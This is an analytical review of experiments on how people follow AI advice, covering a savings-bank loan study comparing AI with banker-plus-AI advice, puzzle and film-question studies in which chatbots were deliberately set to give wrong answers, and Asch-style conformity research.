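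The researchers trained a neural network on roughly a million loans from a large peer-to-peer lending platform. It predicted whether a borrower would default from seven facts: the loan's amount, duration, interest rate, monthly instalment and purpose, and the borrower's income and occupation. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans not used in training. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it would rate the defaulter riskier 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

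The AI rated each loan's risk from 1 (less than a 10% chance of default) to 7 (90% or more) and recommended investing whenever that had a higher expected payoff than keeping the money. For example, a three-year loan at 20% interest turns 100 euros into 173 if the borrower repays, so the AI would recommend it as long as the chance of default was below about 42%.

In a judge-advisor procedure, 27 bankers then rated the risk of ten loans each, drawn at random from a set of 24, and recommended for or against investing. Their only advice was the AI's risk rating. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that bankers could not simply copy it. Two of each banker's recommendations were drawn at random, and the banker earned ten euros for each one that was right.

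The bankers agreed with the AI in 58.5% of cases before seeing its rating and in about 70% afterwards, so they used its advice but still overruled it in about three cases out of ten. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). With only 27 bankers, the data are compatible with their being anywhere from about 8 points less accurate than the AI to about 2 points more accurate.

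Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say did not compromise the advice, but it did not make the advice better than the AI's either. The bankers overruled the AI in 30% of cases, and their final advice was 3 points less accurate than the AI's. When two advisers make opposite recommendations about a loan, exactly one is right, so the bankers were right in roughly 45% of the cases in which they overruled the AI. In slides for a 2023 talk, Yang and colleagues reported that the bankers' recommendations became more accurate after they saw the AI's rating.

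### The ten loans

All customers judged the same ten loans, drawn at random from the 24. The bank insisted that everyone in a group receive the same advice, so for each loan the researchers used the rating and recommendation that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating. About eleven bankers had judged each loan, but customers read that the advice came from one banker. The table shows the two sets of advice, with what 100 euros would have become under the researchers' payoff formula.

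| Loan | Interest, term | AI | Banker with AI | Outcome | 100 euros became |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.25%, 5 years | 6, don't invest | 5, don't invest | Repaid | 231 |
| 2 | 7.26%, 3 years | 2, invest | 2, invest | Repaid | 123 |
| 3 | 5.32%, 3 years | 1, invest | 1, invest | Repaid | 117 |
| 4 | 10.99%, 3 years | 3, invest | 4, invest | Repaid | 137 |
| 5 | 9.99%, 3 years | 3, invest | 5, invest | Default | 0 |
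| 6 | 21.99%, 5 years | 6, don't invest | 6, don't invest | Default | 0 |
| 7 | 15.41%, 5 years | 5, don't invest | 5, don't invest | Default | 0 |
| 8 | 19.99%, 3 years | 4, invest | 5, don't invest | Repaid | 173 |
| 9 | 15.99%, 5 years | 5, don't invest | 4, invest | Repaid | 210 |
| 10 | 7.69%, 3 years | 2, invest | 5, invest | Repaid | 125 |

Each source was right about seven of the ten loans. Their recommendations differed on loans 8 and 9, and their risk ratings differed on six loans. The two sources gave identical advice only on loans 2, 3, 6 and 7, and it was right on all four.

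### What the customers did

Customers received ten euros for taking part. For each loan, they had 100 euros to invest or keep. They made ten decisions without advice and ten more with it. The researchers promised that at least one participant in ten would win a lottery and be paid according to one of their twenty decisions. Twenty people won, so the 100 euros at stake in each decision were worth about 70 cents on average.

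After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned each customer to one of three groups. One group received the AI's advice. Another received the bankers' advice and learned that the banker had worked with an AI. The third received the same advice as the second but believed it came from a banker alone. Yang and colleagues excluded seven customers who had given the same answer for every loan, which left groups of 45, 42 and 43.

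On the four loans with identical advice, 79.2% of final decisions matched the advice when it came from a banker with AI, and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Before any advice, 65.5% of decisions in the banker-with-AI group and 68.9% in the AI group already matched the advice they later received. Agreement thus rose by nearly 14 points in the banker-with-AI group and barely changed in the AI group. If nobody in the banker-with-AI group moved away from the advice, customers in that group switched to it in about 40% of the cases where they had first disagreed.

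The main regression uses all ten loans and adjusts for each customer's age, attitude to risk and first decisions. The estimated effect of adding a banker is 15.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 25 points.

Most of the information in that estimate still comes from four loans. The regression gives every combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so that differences in the advice do not distort the comparison. On the other six loans, only one group saw each version of the advice, so the baselines absorb any difference between the groups, and those loans mainly help to estimate the adjustments. When the researchers ran the regression on the four shared loans alone, the effect was 13.6 points. The advice on all four was right, so the field experiment shows that a banker's involvement made customers more likely to follow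 good advice, but it provides little evidence about bad advice.

The result also depends on the analysis. The same team's earlier report on these customers, in efl insights (2022), used a different regression and all 137 people. There, customers followed a banker's recommendations significantly more than the AI's, but the coefficient for a banker with AI was 0.179 with a standard error of 0.234, which is not significantly different from zero. There is good reason to prefer the later model because it handles the differences in advice better. Still, the effect became significant only after the model changed, so it is less certain than its p-value suggests.

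### Did risk make customers more likely to conform?

Yang and colleagues split the decisions by the adviser's risk rating. On loans rated above 4, customers followed the banker who used AI 21.3 points more often than they followed the AI alone. On the other loans, the difference was 9.4 points and not significant. In their abstract, they report that customers aligned more with human-AI advice than with pure AI advice, "especially when facing more risky investments".

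A banker's involvement added more to the AI's influence on risky loans than on safer ones. This doesn't show that customers follow an AI more as risk rises. The regressions offer only weak evidence on that question, and they suggest that, if anything, customers followed the AI less on risky loans. The baselines, which roughly describe customers who had only the AI's advice, are 0.38 for risky loans and 0.50 for safer ones. HEC Paris' press release, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), attributes the 15.5 points to riskier decisions, although that figure is the average over all loans.

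Even the narrower claim is uncertain. A significant effect in one half of the data and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the halves differ. The researchers ran a separate regression for each half and did not report an interaction test, which would estimate the difference directly. The table gives a rough version of that comparison and adds a 2024 online follow-up in which 87 people judged the same ten loans. Figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

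| Extra agreement with a banker with AI, compared with AI alone | Bank customers, 2021 | Online participants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All loans | 15.5 (4.6) | 7.1 (3.0) |
| Risk rating above 4 | 21.3 (6.0) | 8.9 (4.4) |
| Risk rating of 4 or below | 9.4 (6.2) | 3.7 (4.6) |
| Difference between the halves | 11.9 (8.6) | 5.2 (6.4) |

If risk made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one among bank customers about one time in six. The standard errors of the differences are approximate because the same people appear in both halves. Combining the two experiments gives a gap of about 7.6 points with a standard error of 5.1, still not significant. The 2022 analysis shows a larger gap, about two standard errors, but its overall effect is smaller than the effect in either half, which suggests that the estimates depend a good deal on the statistical model. None of the analyses establishes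 that risk has an effect, though it may well have one, since they all find a gap in the same direction.

The split may also be a poor measure of uncertainty. Yang and colleagues use the adviser's rating as a proxy for it, on the theory that people who feel unsure rely less on the content of a message and more on cues such as who is behind it. But a loan with a 95% chance of default is a fairly clear case. The hardest loans to call are those rated 4, with a 40% to 60% chance of default, and the split puts them in the safer half. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that risk and uncertainty differ but argue that they usually go together. They also report that a split by customers' own first ratings gave consistent results, but they don't print them.

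The rating is also part of the advice, so the two groups did not have the same risky loans. The AI rated four loans above 4, and the bankers rated six above 4. The advice was identical only for loans 6 and 7 in the risky half, where both advisers recommended against investing, and loans 2 and 3 in the safer half, where both recommended investing. Comparing risky with safe loans therefore mostly means comparing warnings with encouragement. Customers may have taken a warning more seriously when it came from a banker, regardless of how uncertain they felt.

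### What the extra agreement was worth

Yang and colleagues report that customers advised by a banker who used AI had payoffs 44.9% higher than those advised by the AI alone. The figure is odd for an experiment in which people who never invested always kept their 100 euros, and most of its size comes from how the researchers measured payoffs.

They analysed log(payoff + 1) instead of the payoff in euros, a common way to keep a few large values from dominating an average. They added 1 because a loan that defaults pays nothing, and zero has no logarithm. On this scale a default counts as 0, an uninvested 100 euros as 4.62, and the 123 euros from loan 2 as 4.82. Avoiding a default is then worth about 22 times as much as choosing loan 2 over keeping the money, compared with about four times as much in euros. The regression coefficient is 0.371, and exp(0.371) − 1 gives the 44.9% gain. The result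 also depends on the currency unit. With payoffs in cents, the same decisions would produce a gain of more than 100%.

A rough calculation in euros gives a smaller number, roughly 10%. On the four shared loans, following the advice left customers 60 euros better off per loan, on average, than doing the opposite, because it avoided two total losses and earned some interest on the other two. If customers followed it in 15.5 more decisions out of every 100, they would gain about 9 euros per decision on a base of about 91.

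That gain exists because the advice on those four loans was right. Over all ten loans, always following the AI would have left a customer with an average of 107 euros per decision, and always following the banker with 111. Investing in every loan would have left them with 112. Both advisers were right seven times out of ten, but they recommended against some of the most profitable loans, including loan 1, which more than doubled the investor's money. The paper says that greater reliance on the banker with AI brought customers "higher material welfare", and on the shared loans it probably did. Over all ten loans, however, customers in the three groups together averaged 115 euros with their first decisions and 111 after advice.

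### What came with the banker's name

The researchers had expected that customers might value a banker and an AI together because each could correct the other, which would lead customers to follow advice from a banker with AI more than the same advice from a banker alone. Customers instead followed the advice from a banker with AI 5.4 points less, a difference that is not significant (standard error 3.7). The experiment thus found a clear effect of adding a banker to the AI but no detectable effect of adding the AI to a banker. The comparison is a fair test of the label because the recommendations were identical. It does not test advice that bankers produce without AI, because the "banker alone" had also seen the AI's ratings.

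The groups were given different information about accuracy, as well as about who was advising them. Customers in both groups that knew about the AI read that, in a test, it had identified 70% of the borrowers who later defaulted. Those who believed they had only a banker saw no accuracy figure, because the bank said customers rarely ask for one. The 70% figure alone doesn't show how accurate the AI was, since an AI that flagged every borrower would identify 100% of defaulters.

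Both descriptions of a banker included a promise that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead the customer. The AI's description did not. Customers may have followed the banker's advice more because a person was involved or because the bank had vouched for the adviser's motives, and the field experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### The online follow-up and emotional trust

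The follow-up in the summer of 2024 removed most of these differences. Yang and colleagues recruited 100 German-speaking participants online and excluded 13, most of whom could not say afterwards which adviser they had been given. Everyone received the bankers' advice from the field experiment, labeled as coming from an AI for half of them and from a banker who had worked with one for the other half. Both groups learned that the advice was correct about 70% of the time, and neither description mentioned commissions.

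In the final decisions, 71% agreed with the banker who used AI and 65% with the AI alone. After adjustment, the difference was 7.1 points, which is statistically significant but less than half the effect in the bank branches. The two estimates are not statistically distinguishable, so the gap between them may be due to chance. Part of the effect in the branches may also have come from the promise about commissions or from being in a bank.

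According to the paper, participants earned a bonus if the payoff from one randomly chosen decision exceeded their fixed fee of £2. But they had the equivalent of 75 pence to invest in each loan, and even loan 1 would have turned that into only £1.73. Either the paper describes the rule imprecisely or no decision could have earned a bonus.

Before they learned which adviser they had, participants estimated that the AI would be right 69% of the time, a banker 65% and a banker with AI 76%. Yang and colleagues rule out these expectations as the explanation, because the effect barely changed when they adjusted for them. This test is weak because random assignment should make expectations about equal in both groups, and adjusting for something that is equal in both groups changes little, even if it drives people's behaviour. A better test would ask whether the effect was larger among people who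 expected more from the banker with AI. Beliefs about competence may also matter, since *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found in an experiment with 285 American adults that labelling financial advice as an expert's made people think its source was more knowledgeable.

The paper's preferred explanation is emotional trust, which means feeling comfortable relying on an adviser rather than judging the adviser competent. The evidence comes from questions that participants answered after their final decisions. On average, emotional trust was not significantly higher for the banker with AI, but it was higher among participants who had been unsure of their first answers. The researchers ran the same test on five possible explanations, including cognitive trust and shared responsibility, and only emotional trust gave a significant result. Its p-value is about 0.01, which would no longer be significant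 after a strict correction for five tests.

Adding emotional trust to the main regression reduced the banker's effect from 7.1 points to 5.9, so emotional trust accounts for about a sixth of the effect on average. Among participants with high uncertainty, it accounts for an estimated 4-point rise in agreement (confidence interval 0.5 to 7.6). The researchers found no such effect among those with low uncertainty. These results are hard to interpret because participants answered the trust questions after receiving the advice. Someone who has just followed an adviser ten times is likely to say that they feel comfortable relying on that adviser, whatever their reason for following the advice.

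The same team explained the results of an earlier experiment differently. In that online study, described in slides from 2023, 300 participants saw the AI's advice under different labels. The slides give the "perceived social influence exerted by human bankers" as the driving factor, which is closer to normative conformity than to comfort. The published paper reports only the 2024 experiment. In both accounts, the banker's presence had an effect that the quality of the advice does not explain, but any more specific conclusion is uncertain.

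### The same effect with bad advice

If a banker's involvement reassures people, there is no reason why it should reassure them only when the advice is right. Suppose it makes customers *d* points more likely to follow any recommendation, and a share *q* of the recommendations is right. Each additional customer who follows right advice makes a right decision, and each who follows wrong advice makes a wrong one. The share of right decisions then changes by

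*d* × *q* − *d* × (1 − *q*) = *d* × (2*q* − 1)

If the effect is 15.5 points and the advice is right 70% of the time, customers' share of right decisions rises by 6.2 points. The share doesn't change if the advice is right half the time, and it falls by 3.1 points if the advice is right 40% of the time. The banker would raise RAIR and lower RSR by the same amount.

Both advisers recommended investing in loan 5, but the borrower defaulted, and anyone who followed the advice lost the whole 100 euros. The banker's advice included a high risk rating for the loan but still recommended investing. Both groups in the online experiment saw the same three wrong recommendations, but the paper does not report results for right and wrong advice separately, so it does not show whether a banker makes people more likely to follow wrong advice.

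Yang and colleagues warn of this danger and call for continuing checks on the quality of advice that people and AI produce together. The pattern may not hold everywhere. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) reports a trial with a hypothetical $20,000 in which Canadians followed a suggestion most closely when it came from a human using an AI tool, but the differences were not statistically significant.

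The finding is commercially attractive for banks. In an HEC Paris press release, lead author Cathy Yang says that a human in the loop "can be a strategic advantage". European rules call for human oversight of high-risk AI to prevent harm. A customer who reads that a banker made the final decision, however, may reasonably assume that someone has checked the AI's work. The bankers in this study did check it and often overruled it, but the advice did not become more accurate. A banker who passed on the AI's output unread could also be presented as having made the final decision, and the customer could not tell the difference.

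## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong, and why?

The savings-bank experiment does not show how people respond to wrong advice. Other researchers have studied this directly by using questions with known answers and choosing in advance which ones the AI would get wrong.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

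In their first study, 359 people in a university laboratory each solved seven such puzzles. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to work alone and gave the other 238 a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared next to each puzzle. Participants could ignore it or ask it anything. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation either way.

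Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

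The 79.8% probably includes many cases in which people would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the test is built so that their mistake is usually the answer the chatbot gave. Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer, so nobody knows which participants changed their minds. If those who opened the chat would have done as well alone as the group without it, they would have solved about 46 of every 100 puzzles on which they saw a wrong answer. They actually solved at most 20. On this rough estimate, the wrong advice lost them at least 26 right answers per 100 puzzles, and their RSR was at most 44%, compared with about 72% in the hotel-review experiment.

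The chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people who had it solved 51% of the puzzles on average, 5 percentage points more than people without it. Accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot's answer was right and fell by 14 when it was wrong. Confidence rose more than accuracy did, from 65% to 77%, and was not significantly lower among participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

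Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about it. Across their three studies, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer adopted it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7% they rejected it and solved the puzzle, which counts as offloading, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. However, the data only show people's answers, not how they reached them. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, and so does someone who had already settled on the same wrong answer before asking.

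### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second study, a time limit did not make people rely on the chatbot more. It should have if people follow wrong advice because they don't stop to think. The 485 participants had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. On the other puzzles, people with the time limit opened the chat 49.9% of the time, against 53.9% without a limit, and adopted the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3% of the time, against 74.6%.

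Shaw and Nave pooled the three studies and concluded that time pressure increases surrender, but the share of cases in which people followed the wrong answer rose by only about 4 points. The larger change was among people who rejected the wrong answer. They solved the puzzle in 6.2% of cases, about 12 points fewer than without time pressure. Time pressure therefore seems to have hurt people's ability to find the right answer more than their willingness to resist the wrong one.

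In the third study, about half of the 450 people recruited online received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
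| Adopted its right answers, if they opened the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Adopted its wrong answers, if they opened the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |

With bonuses and feedback, adoption of wrong answers fell by 22 points, which Shaw and Nave take as evidence that these measures reduce surrender. But accuracy without the chatbot also rose by 22 points, and people who can solve a puzzle themselves have less reason to accept a wrong answer. Accuracy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong was 72% of unaided accuracy in the ordinary group and 71% in the group with bonuses and feedback, so its errors lowered accuracy by about the same proportion in both. The comparison is rough, because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, and the true difference between these percentages could be as large as 15 points in either direction. Still, much of the improvement may have come from people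 working harder on the puzzles, with little change in how they treated the advice.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied feedback on its own. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record, and the fifth tested its influence. In one experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

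When people received feedback, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong did so 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two kinds of assistant as equally persuasive in that case. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so feedback worked by lowering trust in the bad assistant. Outside the laboratory, such evidence often comes late. For example, a customer who follows advice on a five-year loan may wait years to learn whether it was good.

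### Questions that the AI usually got wrong

Participants in these experiments had to give an answer, but people can often say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people had that option. Each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose details that little online text describes, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

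Participants typed their answers, and the researchers counted a blank, an "I don't know" or random typing as declining to answer. In the first experiment, some participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later experiments, participants given AI advice instead saw one of three answers that the model had given earlier. In the last three experiments, the researchers also offered some participants a bonus, which rose by 10 cents for each right answer, fell by 10 cents for each wrong one, and did not change when they declined.

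| Experiment | Bonus | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

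Among participants without a bonus in experiments 2 to 4, the share of right answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. The share of questions they declined to answer was about 28% without the AI and 1% with it, and the share they got wrong was about 45% and 89%. Per 100 questions, about 26 of the extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced a right answer, so the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Two of the AI's 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, matched ones that the researchers accepted. Someone who simply copied the AI would therefore have been right up to 11% of the time, about as often as participants who had the AI and no bonus.

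Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People who declined gave 17% of the responses in the no-AI group, which could partly explain its lower average. But even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the average for the rest would have been about 36.

The bonus helped a little. With it, participants asked the AI for an average of 4.9 answers rather than 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 rather than 5.3 in experiment 3. Among participants with the AI, those with the bonus got 5 to 7 more questions right out of 100 than those without it. The bonus had only a small effect on how often people declined, and that effect was much the same with or without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the bonus to make people decline more often and the AI to weaken that effect.

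Under the bonus rule, anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should decline, and someone who declined every question would lose nothing. In experiment 3, people without the AI lost an average of about half a cent per question, and people with it lost about 6 cents.

### How much depends on the error rate

The researchers made the AI wrong half the time in Shaw and Nave's studies and nearly always in the film questions, because they needed many errors to measure how people respond to them. The figures therefore do not show how often people end up with wrong answers when they use an ordinary chatbot, because that also depends on how often the chatbot errs.

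The first puzzle study gives an idea of the difference. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of the puzzles and people respond to it as they did in the study, they will solve, in per cent,

71.0 × *a* + 31.5 × (1 − *a*)

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so having it raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people would solve about 69% of the puzzles. They would open the chat and adopt a wrong answer on about 2 puzzles in 100, compared with 21 in 100 when the chatbot is right half the time.

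But if the chatbot makes few errors, people might check it less and follow a larger share of its mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

Shaw and Nave randomly assigned who had access to the chatbot and when it was wrong, so the accuracy figures reflect effects of access. But participants chose when to open the chat, and the 79.8% figure covers only puzzles on which they did. Those who opened it often scored 4.44 on a trust-in-AI scale, compared with 3.45 for those who opened it once or never. People who avoided the chatbot might have followed its wrong answers less often than frequent users did if they had seen them.

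Shaw and Nave also describe a "dose–response relationship": the more people used the chatbot, the more closely their accuracy followed its quality. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy users may have differed from light users in other ways. The film experiments handled this better. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared next to every question whether participants wanted it or not, and declining still fell from 35% to 1%.

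### Who follows wrong advice more often

Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of adopting wrong answers in the puzzle studies. People one standard deviation above average on the trust scale had 4.4 times the odds of an average person of adopting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. The odds were about half as high for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition (how much people enjoy effortful thinking), and a little over a third as high for each additional standard deviation on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence.

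These traits seem to matter at different points. In the first study, people with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often, but once they opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers. People with higher fluid intelligence were better at rejecting them. Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion.

Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just adopted the chatbot's answers. That would make trust look like a stronger cause of following the advice than it is. The fluid-intelligence test also came after the puzzles, but a person's opinion of a chatbot is less likely to affect their test score.

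Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, studied attitudes with a different task. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half photographs and half computer-generated, and asked which were real. Each face came with guidance that participants believed was from an AI or from people. The guidance was right exactly half the time, and payment did not depend on performance.

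Participants' answers matched the AI's guidance on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. With human guidance, the figures were 30.2 and 16.7, and total agreement did not differ significantly between the two sources. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it when it was right and disregarding it when it was wrong. But these figures measure only agreement, and people who ignored the guidance would produce a similar pattern. In an earlier study without guidance, participants judged about 67% of faces correctly. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the guidance would agree with it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of the 40 where it was wrong, a slightly larger gap than Pearson and colleagues observed.

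Compared with that baseline, correct AI guidance added about 4 right answers, and incorrect guidance added about 5 wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 66%, almost the same as without guidance. These figures are approximate because the baseline comes from other participants.

Among people who received AI guidance, those with fewer worries about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Pearson and colleagues measured this ability with *d′*, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell them apart and about 3 for someone who almost always can. The average in the AI group was 0.87, and each extra point on a five-point scale of attitudes went with a *d′* about 0.19 lower. This relationship appeared for the questionnaire's items about worries but not for those about benefits. The group with human guidance showed no significant relationship, but Pearson and colleagues did not report a test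 of whether the two groups differed. As in the puzzle studies, participants answered the questionnaire after the task.

### Why people follow wrong advice

If people follow wrong advice to save effort, they should do so less when they are paid for accuracy or enjoy thinking, and more when time is short. The evidence partly supports this. Bonuses, with or without feedback, reduced the number of wrong answers, and people with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking more, were somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice. But the time limit in the puzzle study made little difference to how often people adopted wrong answers or opened the chat.

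A wish to avoid work explains what people did on the film questions even less well. Participants could decline to answer by leaving the box blank, which took almost no effort, but in experiments 2 and 3 those without a bonus asked the AI for help on more than five of the six questions. They seem to have cared more about giving an answer, perhaps because the researchers had asked for one, than about avoiding work.

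People may also trust the AI for good reason, because chatbots usually give them right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because their AI was almost always wrong, but nothing in the experiment told participants that. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were frequently right except about the car in one Italian comedy. Someone who knew the answer to about a quarter of the questions and expected a chatbot to do better was being sensible, even though following it led to wrong answers. Much of this was not over-reliance by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, which judges a decision on the information available at the time.

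Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational" when the AI is statistically better than the person. The trust explanation predicts that people will rely on the AI at first and stop when they learn that it errs. Jones and colleagues found this pattern, and it may also explain part of the effect of feedback on the puzzles. Trust alone explains less well why a bonus without feedback made people ask the AI less often. The bonus gave them no new information about the AI, and if they trusted it to be better than they were, a reward for accuracy gave them a reason to ask it more.

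Marcoccia and colleagues prefer a third account, in which a fluent answer lowers the confidence threshold people must reach before they respond. It predicts fewer refusals even when nobody asked for the advice, and the fourth experiment found this. But the same result would follow if the threshold stayed the same and the AI's answer raised people's confidence above it. Under the bonus rule in experiment 2, people with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, well above the 50% at which answering starts to pay. People without it reported 37.7 and still answered 79% of the questions. These ratings are not exact probabilities, but as far as they go, it was the group without the AI that answered too readily. The AI's answers mainly gave people confidence they should not have had. To show that the threshold had moved, researchers would need to compare how confident people are when they just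 barely decide to answer, with and without an AI.

People may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong. In the third puzzle study, participants were about as confident when the chatbot's answer was wrong as when it was right, and those with higher fluid intelligence caught more errors. Jones and colleagues found that assistants arguing for a true answer had little advantage over those arguing for a false one, except when participants were already very confident in their own position. In the film experiments, nothing in the AI's reply showed that it was wrong, so people who had not seen the film, or had forgotten the detail, could not have caught the error by thinking harder. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

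In the three film experiments that offered a bonus, the AI lowered the share of right answers by an average of about 18 percentage points without the bonus and 13 with it. Roughly a quarter of the loss disappeared when a wrong answer cost 10 cents, so inability to detect errors cannot explain all of it. Some people had a better answer and gave it up when no money was at stake. The rest of the loss is harder to explain. People may have believed the AI knew better, or 10 cents may have been too little to make them defend their own answers. Social pressure is a less likely cause here, since participants typed their answers in private with only one AI, though it could matter more when several AIs agree.

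## Do people conform to AIs as they conform to groups of people?

The film questions are a poor test of social pressure, because someone who doesn't know the colour of a cartoon turtle has a reason to copy the answer on the screen even without that pressure. A better test uses a question that people can easily answer without help, so that ignorance cannot explain why they follow a wrong answer. Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) used such a question.

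### Matching lines in front of a group

Asch seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The two wrong lines differed from the fourth by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. All but one of the students were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The one real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of their answers before giving his own.

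People who match these lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 participants in groups that unanimously gave wrong answers made mistakes in 36.8% of the rounds where this happened. About a quarter never went along with the group, and some did nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that most answers were independent, a fact that accounts of the experiment often play down.

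Participants could see which line matched, but Asch's interviews suggest that the group made them doubt what they saw. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group right, which is informational conformity. Others went along because they did not want to spoil his results, or wanted to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. These motives are closer to normative conformity.

Another version of Asch's experiment helps to separate the two kinds of influence. Deutsch and Gerard, who introduced the distinction in 1955, predicted that normative influence would be weaker when answers were anonymous. When Asch's participants heard the group's answers but wrote their own in private, conformity fell to about a third of its earlier level, according to the textbook chapter *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*. This suggests that about two-thirds of the conformity depended on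 having to disagree out loud.

Participants answered wrongly in 3.6% of rounds when one other person gave a wrong answer, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did, and larger groups added little. Unanimity mattered more than group size. One partner who answered correctly cut errors by three quarters, and even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority's reduced them to 9%.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 recruits and still found the effect. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also describe a smaller experiment from 1996 in which a reward halved conformity on an easy task but raised it on a hard one. We would expect this if people conform for social reasons when they know the answer and look to others for information when they don't.

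### One AI and an easy picture

*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) adapted this approach to AI. In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers classified images, a task simple enough for them to do perfectly without help. An AI gave some of them wrong recommendations, and a substantial share followed them anyway. An earlier conference version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), reported three studies in which 1,085 people followed the wrong advice in between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks.

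These rates are below the 37% for Asch's groups but well above the 3.6% for a single human opponent. The comparison is loose because Asch's participants sat in a room with their opponents, while the crowd-workers did paid piecework online. In a direct comparison by Liel and Zalmanson, workers followed the algorithm's recommendations more often than identical ones from humans. The project's first report, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020), found the AI's wrong advice persuasive even compared with advice presented as coming from a crowd.

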